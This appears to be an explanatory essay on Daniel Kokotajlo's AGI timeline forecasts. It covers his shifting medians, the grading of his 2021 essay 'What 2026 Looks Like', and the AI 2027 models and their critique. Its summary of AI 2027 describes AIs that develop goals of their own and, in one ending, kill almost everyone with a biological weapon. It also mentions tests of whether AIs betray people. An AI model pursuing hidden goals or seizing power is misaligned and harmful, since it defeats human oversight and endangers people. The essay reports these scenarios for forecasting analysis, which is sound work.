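# Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI timelines and how his forecasts have scored

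## How his estimate came down to 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster and the executive director of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of how AI may develop and estimates of when, which researchers call "AI timelines". He previously worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a governance researcher on scenario planning, and when he left he called for the leading AI companies to be more transparent. He has published his own timelines since 2020. At first, he mostly argued with people whose dates were decades later than his.

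His dates draw attention largely because of his August 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI before ChatGPT existed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the essay's date could take it for a rough history of those years. Alexander is hardly neutral, since he has written a scenario with Kokotajlo. But Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster whose dates are later than his, also credited him. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue, she counted him among a small set of people whose recorded views in 2020 had turned out more correct than hers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed how people had just revised their timelines, starting with the project's new dates, which he thought somewhat too early.

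### Medians, modes and milestones

Most of Kokotajlo's figures are medians, the dates by which he gives a 50% chance that some milestone has arrived. The mode is the most likely year. The median is later than the mode when a forecaster gives a lot of probability to late dates, as nearly everyone does with AI. Suppose someone writing in 2025 gives 8% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 11% to 2029, 8% to 2030, 18% to the five years after that, and 20% to anything later, including never. The mode is 2027. The running total is 28% at the end of 2027 and 43% a year later, and it passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029. This person can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 72% chance that it will end without the milestone.

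In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with newer medians, which makes the change of view look bigger than it was.

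A date also needs a milestone, and there are several in play. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In its record of Kokotajlo's views the project takes it to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other milestones are narrower and should come earlier:

- Automated Coder (AC): a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
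- Superhuman coder (SC), the milestone in *AI 2027*: AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineers, much faster and in many copies. This is a somewhat higher bar than AC.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

### The figures

The table gives his stated figures. Those up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's retrospective, except for that month's AC figure. That figure and the April ones are from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August range is from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the SAR figures and the November range for TED-AI are from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo gave the last figure in Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*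 (2026). Most of the figures from 2026 are "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which the forecaster adjusts a model's output for whatever the model leaves out.

| Date | Figure (median unless stated) | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070, inferred from 30% by 2040 | Human-machine intelligence parity |
| Early 2020 | About 2050, inferred from 40% by 2040 | High-level machine intelligence |
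| November 2020 | About 50% by 2030 | "Point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Unspecified; the project counts it as AGI |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | Unspecified; the project counts it as AGI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Unspecified; the project counts it as AGI |
| November 2023 | 2027 (four years away) | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| January 2024 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2024 | About 50% within three years | AGI |
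| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up AI research) |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | AC |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | AC |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier than in January | TED-AI |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (80% range: January 2027 to April 2030) | AC |
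| August 2026 | 50% before 2029 | SAR |
| 10 November 2026 | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) | SAR |
| 10 November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range given for the authors) | TED-AI |
| 27 November 2026 | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Full automation of AI research |

The dates in the middle column are for different milestones, as the right-hand column shows. In January 2026 his AC and TED-AI medians were about a year apart, so about a year of the difference between the AC date of August 2026 and the AGI dates of 2025 comes from the definitions alone. The "point of no return" is the time after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, and it could fall before or after AGI. Cotra suspected in 2023 that Kokotajlo generally preferred to talk about a weaker endpoint than she did.

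A smaller inconsistency is that the dates may not all rest on the same assumption. Until August 2026 the project had not settled whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Since then it has forecast the second. For Kokotajlo the difference may be slight, because in 2023 he was already assuming that governments and companies would delay the field by no more than a year. Bare years are also imprecise (the project plots "2030" as the middle of 2030), so I would not read much into any single change of a year or less.

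### From 2070 to 2029

Kokotajlo started following AI around 2013 and thought AGI was plausible within his lifetime, but the AI Futures Project found no numbers from before 2018. In 2018 he entered a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, and by early 2020 he was at 40% for a similar question. Neither entry is a median, so the first two rows are reconstructions that depend on a guess about how the rest of the probability falls after 2040. The project guessed medians of 2070 and 2050, each with a "maybe" attached. Other guesses are just as defensible. If the chance per year stays constant, 30% over 22 years gives a median of about 2061, and 40% over 20 years gives about 2047. The entries do show that he then thought AGI by 2040 was less likely than not.

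His estimate fell fastest in 2020, by about twenty years in less than a year. By November he gave a 50% chance of a point of no return by 2030. The change to this milestone may explain part of the drop, but probably not much of it, since nine months later he put the median of his timelines in general at 2029.

Kokotajlo says he began researching AGI timelines and forming an independent view in 2020. He considered about half a dozen ways of forecasting AGI, including polls of AI scientists, extrapolation of world economic output, and inference from stock prices. He came to prefer a model that Cotra had drafted at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The model estimates how much computing power ("compute") it would take to train a transformative AI and when that much will be available. It treats better algorithms as a reduction in the compute required. Nobody knows how much compute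 is required, so the forecaster spreads probability over a very wide range of amounts, and the forecast date depends heavily on where that spread is centred.

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) was an attempt to get people to argue about that spread directly. In its thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" makes computers twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, faster in 2016, and the reader works out what happens over the next five years. OpenAI made its language model GPT-3 with about 10^23 operations; in the hypothetical it makes something with 10^35. Kokotajlo sketched what people could build with that much compute and the ideas of 2020, then asked how likely it was that some of it would be transformative. He thought his answer strongly supported his timelines.

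My own arithmetic shows why the answer matters so much. If a forecaster is 90% sure that twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, and spreads that 90% evenly over them, each tenfold increase adds 7.5 percentage points and the total passes 50% during the seventh. A forecaster who is only 50% sure needs all twelve to reach 50%. The even spread is a weak assumption, because a trillion times more compute might well be enough even if a million times more is nowhere near enough. Imagining what one could build with a trillion times more is not much help in judging whether a million times more would be enough.

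Kokotajlo's median next fell in 2022, from 2029 to 2027, but the evidence for this is limited. In the December 2022 remark that the project cites, he said only that his timelines had shortened somewhat since the 2021 essay. The 2027 figure comes from February 2025, when he wrote that his median had been 2027 since 2022. The project's account doesn't settle whether working at OpenAI changed his mind, because it contradicts itself about when he joined. It quotes him as saying that he joined in early 2022 with a median of 2029, then states that he joined in late 2022 and that his median dropped to 2027. If he joined early in the year, he could have worked there for most of a year before his median dropped, but if he joined late, the drop coincided with his arrival and with the release of ChatGPT.

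### The 2023 dialogue

Kokotajlo gave his fullest explanation for 2027 in November 2023, when he was still at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, got him to argue in writing for three hours with Cotra and with Ege Erdil, who was then at the research group Epoch. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

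Kokotajlo and Cotra were using more or less the same model, which the researcher Tom Davidson had extended to include how much AI would speed up AI research before AGI. They disagreed about how much compute AGI would require, and Kokotajlo's estimate was a few orders of magnitude lower. One reason was that he had become less enthusiastic about comparisons with the human brain. He no longer thought that existing models were simply too small.

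Kokotajlo's other reason was that he thought an AI could learn to do long tasks, such as running a company, from a lot of training on short tasks and a little on long ones. On another view, it would have to train mostly on tasks with feedback months away, which would take an enormous amount of compute. His example was 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about twelve days) each. If a short data point stands for about one second, each part comes to 10^14 seconds of experience. Making all 100 trillion data points as long as the long tasks would take 10^20 seconds. The assumption about how much long training is needed could therefore account for a good deal of the disagreement about dates.

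Cotra said that she now agreed with both points, but her estimate was still nine years later than his because she had several practical doubts. Language models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples, and they failed on unusual inputs. Products were also arriving later than she had expected, with 2023 bringing roughly the ones she had pictured for 2021. She didn't consider any of these problems fatal, but she argued that if the question is whether something will take four years or longer, almost any uncertainty makes longer more likely.

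Kokotajlo partly conceded the point about the lag. He had assumed that at least one lab would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI, and he now called that assumption a planning fallacy. He said tedious engineering and the labs' lack of conviction might be the bottleneck for the next five years. But he thought they would add a few years' delay at most, because much of what slows down a consumer product does not apply to a tool that a lab builds for its own researchers.

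The argument that seems to have influenced Kokotajlo most started from GPT-4, which could already code fairly well. He did not think it would take ten years to get from there to a system that did the work of a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times the speed. He was then on one of OpenAI's capabilities teams, and he guessed that with such a system its research could go about ten times faster, even without extra chips. Cotra replied that ten times is a lot, and that systems that look like engineers would take time to integrate before they delivered that speedup. Kokotajlo's job informed his guess, but nobody had yet used such a system.

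Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about the "compute overhang". For a few years companies could scale up just by spending more on readily available chips, but after that they would have to wait for the semiconductor industry to expand. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not come before that point, while Cotra thought it was more likely to come after, which stretched her distribution by years.

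Erdil objected to the whole approach. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. In that case his dates would be close to Cotra's, but otherwise he saw no clear path to AGI and defaulted to much longer timescales. He also thought that Kokotajlo made too little allowance for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the planning fallacy is no reason to halve the slope of Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip). I think he is right about trends in compute, but his answer is less convincing about the step from compute to working systems, where he had just admitted to the fallacy himself.

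In a later review of *AI Timelines*, a LessWrong reader judged that Kokotajlo had expected somewhat too much progress by 2024, but that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. The reader's own view had moved to about halfway between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's. Erdil's view has moved too. In 2023 his median for the automation of remote jobs was about 2063, while Patel gives his median for full automation as 2040, though the two questions are not quite the same. The four years in Kokotajlo's estimate end in November 2027.

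He stayed at 2027 for more than a year after the dialogue. In February 2024 he said he expected to need some money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%. In January 2025 he again gave 2027 as his median. The date had been about five years away when he first settled on it and was now under three years away, so keeping it meant he thought progress was roughly on schedule.

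## "What 2026 Looks Like" and its grades

The 2021 essay grew out of a workshop Kokotajlo announced that June in *Vignettes workshop* (2021). Participants were to write plausible histories of the future of AI, criticize the implausible parts of each other's drafts, and revise. He published his on 6 August, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then took that year as given, wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of, and continued year by year to 2026. He thought most writers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, which isn't how the real world works. He also found debates about AI too abstract, and hoped that filling in dates and numbers would show him which possibilities were coherent.

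A story like this is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each year has a 50% chance of being broadly right given the years before it, the chance that all five are right is about 3%. Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge from the story quickly. He asked anyone who later criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed story from 2021.

### The story

In the essay's account of 2022, the leading AI companies have models about the size of GPT-3 that also handle images and perhaps sound. The companies turn these models into chatbots, which people pay for because they are fun. Programmers start to build what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model each do one job and pass the work on. For example, if a user asks for a USB stick, a general assistant passes the request to a "smart buyer" that compares prices and orders one. Neither the chatbots nor the bureaucracies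 are very useful yet.

By 2023 in the scenario, the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training them costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses up a significant share of Nvidia's chips, but revenue covers the training cost within a year or so. The hype is enormous, and most of the new apps don't work.

In "What 2026 Looks Like", the hype begins to fade in 2024. Nobody trains a substantially bigger model, and the largest training run uses about 5×10^25 operations, more than a hundred times what GPT-3 used. New factories ease the chip shortage, while the US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Russia and political campaigns use language models for propaganda, and chatbots nudge their users towards approved opinions.

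"What 2026 Looks Like" predicts that in 2025 AI will play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. Developers achieve this by building a language model into a larger system and training the whole system by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Models now have trillions of parameters, and developers care more about making them run longer before they answer than about making them bigger. (Kokotajlo doesn't explain how they got that large when his forecast for 2024 included nothing much bigger.) Safety researchers set traps to see whether AIs will betray people. Some of the results are alarming, but they persuade nobody, because people can get the AIs to do almost anything.

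In the scenario, AI assistants finally work in 2026, for serious economic tasks and for playing video games with their users. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly. The stock market is booming and there is another chip shortage, but world economic growth has not sped up. The internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Chatbots talk about their feelings and desires because users find that more interesting than hearing them deny having any.

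### Spicer's grades

In February 2025 Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting group Sage, graded the first three years. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, noted anything in them that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction. Some were precise, and some were as loose as "In 2022, the hype is building". Each prediction got two scores, on scales that Arb Research had used to grade three science fiction writers:

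- Correctness: 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 2 for unambiguously right.
- Difficulty: 1 for something already generally known, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculative but on trend, 4 for above trend or oddly detailed, 5 for prescient with no trend to go on.

Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score between 0 and 10. Spicer reported a mean correctness of 1.43 and a mean smartness of 3.37. The table shows the counts, and the means in every row except the last can be calculated from them.

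| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Sum of the rows | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |
| Totals as published | 19 | 8 | 6 | 35 | 1.43 |

The published totals are short by one ambiguous prediction and one wrong one. Spicer first recorded 33 predictions, and an AI model then found two more about 2022, so a likely explanation is that Spicer added those two to the rows but not to the column totals. That does not explain the mean of 1.43, which would require 50 points over 35 predictions. The rows give 47 points over 35, or 1.34, and the published columns give 46 over 33, or 1.39. Spicer changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, so the table and the mean may come from different versions of the spreadsheet.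 The discrepancy matters little, because on either count somewhat more than half of the predictions were right and no more than a fifth were wrong.

Spicer spent about an hour scoring the predictions and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Lifland did not carefully review every prediction and does not endorse every score.

The predictions were less accurate for later years, as Spicer expected. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and Spicer thought the essay had, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do. Spicer was most impressed by the predictions about revenue, that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024, and that training one would take 5×10^25 operations. The last two are nearly the same prediction. The 5×10^25 figure also had weak support at first, because Spicer's spreadsheet cited a model that took only 3.5×10^24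 operations to train, less than a tenth of the forecast. A reader pointed to Grok-2, at about 3×10^25, and Spicer changed the source.

Spicer thought Kokotajlo was most wrong in predicting that the hype would fade and the chip shortage would end. Seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Another reader thought the hype prediction was exactly right.

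For comparison, Spicer gave Arb's average scores for Isaac Asimov, 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about three and a half. Kokotajlo is also known as a forecaster largely because he has been right, whereas Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned Arb's report, explained in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted thinkers whose fame did not come from having been right.

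Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the average difficulty of the predictions that earned points, weighted by the points they earned. It is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. Kokotajlo's points therefore came mostly from predictions that Spicer rated between expert consensus and speculation in line with a trend. Every prediction that Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Hindsight may have made some of the correct predictions look easier than they were in 2021.

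### Alexander's verdict and Kokotajlo's own

Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, was more generous. "He got it all right", he wrote on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, then listed exceptions. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than 2024, AI beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda did not come. He left out the predictions about chip factories and fading hype. He also wrote that the essay came two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was about sixteen months.

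Kokotajlo's own assessment is more critical than Alexander's. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him for the magazine Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo thought events had stayed closer to the story than he had expected. He said he had reasoned about the obvious next step for the technology of 2021 and "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

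Kokotajlo conceded that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. Collier asked whether this was a general weakness of people with short timelines, who may forget that things take longer in the physical world. He called that a myth and said he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, and he now thought there were billions. Collier pointed out that she had asked about physical things, not the spread of chatbots. He replied that chip factories were only one physical thing among many, and that he had not predicted robots everywhere. That is a fair defence of the essay as a whole, but chip supply is the physical constraint that matters most for his AGI dates.

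Kokotajlo first said that he had basically missed on propaganda. He later said that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or might be close to nothing. If nobody can tell these apart, the prediction is hard to grade. His prediction of separate political internets is a clearer miss. In the story, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. Instead, Kokotajlo told Collier, Elon Musk bought Twitter and plenty of left-wing users stayed. He had assumed that technology companies would keep steering political debate through moderation, but many of them stopped or changed sides.

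AI agents arrived about when Kokotajlo expected, but developers trained language models on mathematics, coding and web research rather than on games. He had imagined that Diplomacy would be the breakthrough. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but by his account it matched people only when they didn't know they were playing against a machine. Assistants that play video games with their users did not catch on either. Processing the images is expensive and would bring in little revenue, and he said he should have done some rough calculations on the business side.

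Collier also judged that the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models did not come true, and Kokotajlo agreed. Spicer had picked the same prediction as one of the three most impressive. Graders can reasonably disagree about it, because companies did train some bigger models that year and "substantially" has no fixed meaning.

### What the grades can test

Forecasters usually grade probabilities. The Brier score, for instance, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The penalty for being 90% sure of something that doesn't happen is 0.81, while the penalty for being 60% sure is 0.36. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to the events in his story, so we can't tell from the grades whether he was overconfident. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer considers a Brier score inappropriate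 for texts like this but thinks subjective grades can still be informative. These grades vary a lot between graders. When Spicer had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, which probably explains part of the gap.

There is also no good baseline. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, each for the year ahead, and scored 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The same calculation gives 54% and 67% for Spicer's rows. That lead is weak evidence of better forecasting, because the annual forecasts are meant to be falsifiable, while Spicer's set includes claims that are hard to get wrong, such as the one about hype building in 2022.

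When many people answer the same numerical questions, it is easier to see who did better than the crowd. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The nearest equivalent to these data for 2021 would be the other stories from Kokotajlo's workshop, if someone graded them on Spicer's scales. Another candidate is a list of predictions that one reader wrote in half an hour in reply to the essay. It predicted that AI would pass the US multistate bar exam in 2023, which GPT-4 did.

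If enough people make bold forecasts, some will look prescient by chance, and without rival forecasts for comparison it is hard to rule this out for Kokotajlo's essay. He told Collier that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked", though he admitted that a few people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. Other bold forecasts have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. Still, chance is probably not the whole explanation, because few people in 2021 published anything as detailed as Kokotajlo's essay.

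A LessWrong reader asked Kokotajlo whether he had predicted unusually well or had just looked at the right things before other people did. He answered that the best way to predict well is to look at the right things while nobody else is looking and then do some fairly basic extrapolation. He also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the essay about right when it came out. His correct predictions were only modestly difficult on Spicer's scale, which fits this account. Spotting the right trends early is a real skill, but it probably gives him less of an advantage now that so many people are watching the same ones.

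The biggest limit is that the essay stops before AGI. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was about 2029 when he wrote it, and he never published his unfinished draft for 2027, in which AI takes over. In a later note under *What 2026 looks like*, he said that many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away had found the story plausible, and he thought they had missed what it implied. He challenged them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up AI research or take over, and that the AI in the story didn't already have in at least a weak form.

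Their reaction is also a reason not to treat the grades as evidence for his dates. An event is evidence for one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose people with short timelines had given a world like the essay's a 30% chance, and people with long timelines had given it 20%. Its arrival should then multiply the odds on short timelines by 1.5, which turns an even chance into 60%. If both groups had found it equally plausible, the odds should not change. The essay's accuracy does support the trends in computing power and spending that Kokotajlo was extrapolating. But his dispute with Cotra was mainly about how much computing power AGI would take, which the essay can't settle because it ends before AGI.

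## AI 2027 and the move from 2027 to about 2030

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, like the 2021 essay, but carried the story past AGI. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people.

In the scenario, the leading AI company, called OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its software progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. In early 2027 its AIs come close to automating coding completely, and China steals its best model. Better AIs then do better research, which produces better AIs, and the company goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Staff notice signs that the AIs have goals of their own, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on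 whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and end up with an AI that does what they want, though they can't be sure of it at the time. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the authors wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look too confident.

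Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when he and Lifland began the first draft in early 2024. As Lifland described it to AXRP, Kokotajlo thought that AIs mainly lacked skill at long projects and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such projects might be enough. This was close to his argument in the 2023 dialogue. He also thought every benchmark he knew of would reach its ceiling by the end of 2027 if trends continued.

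By the time *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. 2027 was still the team's mode, so the date was defensible. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided this would take a lot of extra time without changing any of the implications. In the discussion under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a team member said it had been too late for a rewrite.

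### Two models of when AI will automate coding

*AI 2027* came with a supplement by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that explained why 2027 was plausible. The date did not come from the supplement, which the team worked on in parallel with the story. Lifland estimates that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Kokotajlo has said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

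Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict when the first superhuman coder would arrive. They defined this milestone as the point when a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

Their simpler model, "time horizon extension", extrapolates a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and checks which ones AIs can do. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of early 2025, had that horizon, and the forecast starts from it. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how fast the horizon was doubling and how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. They added about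 four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. They also assumed that progress would speed up as AI did more of the research.

The other model, "benchmarks-and-gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering problems. The forecaster estimates when AIs will match the best humans on it, then adds time for each remaining gap between those problems and real work. The gaps include longer tasks, bigger codebases, and vague instructions with no automatic tests, plus an allowance for unknown gaps. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to about 42 months at the pace of progress in 2024.

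Lifland and Jurkovic also had forecasters from a company called FutureSearch fill in the second model. The medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges in brackets, were:

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
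| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Kokotajlo gave an early version of benchmarks-and-gaps as his main reason for moving his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. He added that it probably convinced him because events such as the "pretraining slowdown" had already shaped his intuitions. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and scaling up this stage had started to bring smaller gains. His caution was sensible, because the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast depends heavily on whose estimates it uses. FutureSearch's median was four years later than Lifland's and five years later than Jurkovic's.

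### The extrapolation, step by step

The core of time horizon extension is one line of arithmetic:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that remain. Suppose that AIs can do one-hour tasks today and that automating coding requires a horizon of three work-years. A work-year is 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to grow 6,000-fold, which takes about 12.55 doublings. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both put the doubling time at 5.5 months, according to the AI Futures Project. At that pace, the horizon would reach three work-years in 12.55 × 5.5, or about 69, months.

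Now let each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 5.5 months, the second 4.95, the third about 4.46, and so on. The total for n doublings is 5.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1, which for 12.55 doublings comes to about 40 months. Researchers call this kind of growth "superexponential". The assumption removes 29 months from the forecast without any change to the present horizon, the requirement or the current doubling time. The result is also sensitive to the exact percentage:

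| Each doubling takes | Months to three work-years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The same time | 69 | Never |
| 5% less than the last | 52 | 110 |
| 10% less than the last | 40 | 55 |
| 15% less than the last | 32 | 37 |

With a 10% reduction, the horizon becomes infinite 14 months before steady doubling would get it to three work-years, so the horizon required for a superhuman coder matters much less. Lifland's median requirement was ten work-years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half, an 80-fold difference. This would put their dates 28 months apart if the horizon doubled steadily every 4.5 months, their figure for early 2025, but only about eight months apart with the 10% reduction. That helps explain how both got a median of 2027 from this model.

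Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In the original model, the reduction in each successive doubling time was fixed at 10%.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the two models, based on the write-up and the code. It mainly criticized the superexponential curve. titotal considered the arguments for the curve thin, and pointed out that it reaches infinity on the same date whatever the present time horizon is, even a few nanoseconds. METR's data could not settle the matter, because titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, and by 2030 one was infinite while the other had reached only a few months.

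titotal also ran the model backwards. In the past, it implied, AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all, which makes no sense. The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to assume that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code used 3.06.

Another complaint was about the curve of rising time horizons on the *AI 2027* website, which neither forecasting model had produced. In its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the models used 10%. Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that it did not represent them. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions of the curve with new AI models plotted on it, and Kokotajlo said that one new result was consistent with the scenario's prediction but that it was far too early to tell. Because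 the curve did not come from the forecasting models, a new AI model that landed on it was not evidence for the forecast. The write-up also fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

Lifland replied in a comment for himself and Kokotajlo. He apologised for the graph, conceded that the write-up had been unclear about RE-Bench, dropped one argument for superexponential growth, and awarded titotal $500. But he maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. He also wrote that the critique would not significantly move the team's overall median, but later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

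The edit was justified. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the corrections together moved Lifland's median in the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The bug titotal had exposed accounted for only nine months of the shift. Most of the rest came from corrections Lifland had made in May after feedback from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest of these allowed for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software takes more research than the last.

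Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues defended the possibility of superexponential growth, and thought in hindsight that they should have given it more than a 45% chance. They argued that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition, which steady doubling would never reach. They also argued that the skills needed for long tasks, such as planning and correcting mistakes, carry over from one task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. They replied to the objection about nanoseconds that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time.

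These are decent reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but much weaker reasons to expect it by 2027. Lifland's own intuition was that substantial superexponential growth would start once horizons reached somewhere between weeks and months, and he admitted the formula was too aggressive at short horizons.

titotal and the team also disagreed about whether a model like this is worth publishing. titotal objected to people making life decisions based on a "shoddy" toy model that looks rigorous. The team answered that people can't avoid making assumptions about AGI, since even someone who decides to go to law school is implicitly betting that it won't arrive too soon, and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. That is a good argument for building the model, but it doesn't address the worry that readers would mistake guesses for measurements. In December 2025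 the team added a disclaimer to *Timelines Forecast* that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### From 2028 to the end of 2029

In June Lifland said Kokotajlo had not yet studied the corrected model in depth. In August Kokotajlo gave a median of about the end of 2029, citing a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He said he directionally agreed with Greenblatt's view but didn't say how much the corrections had contributed.

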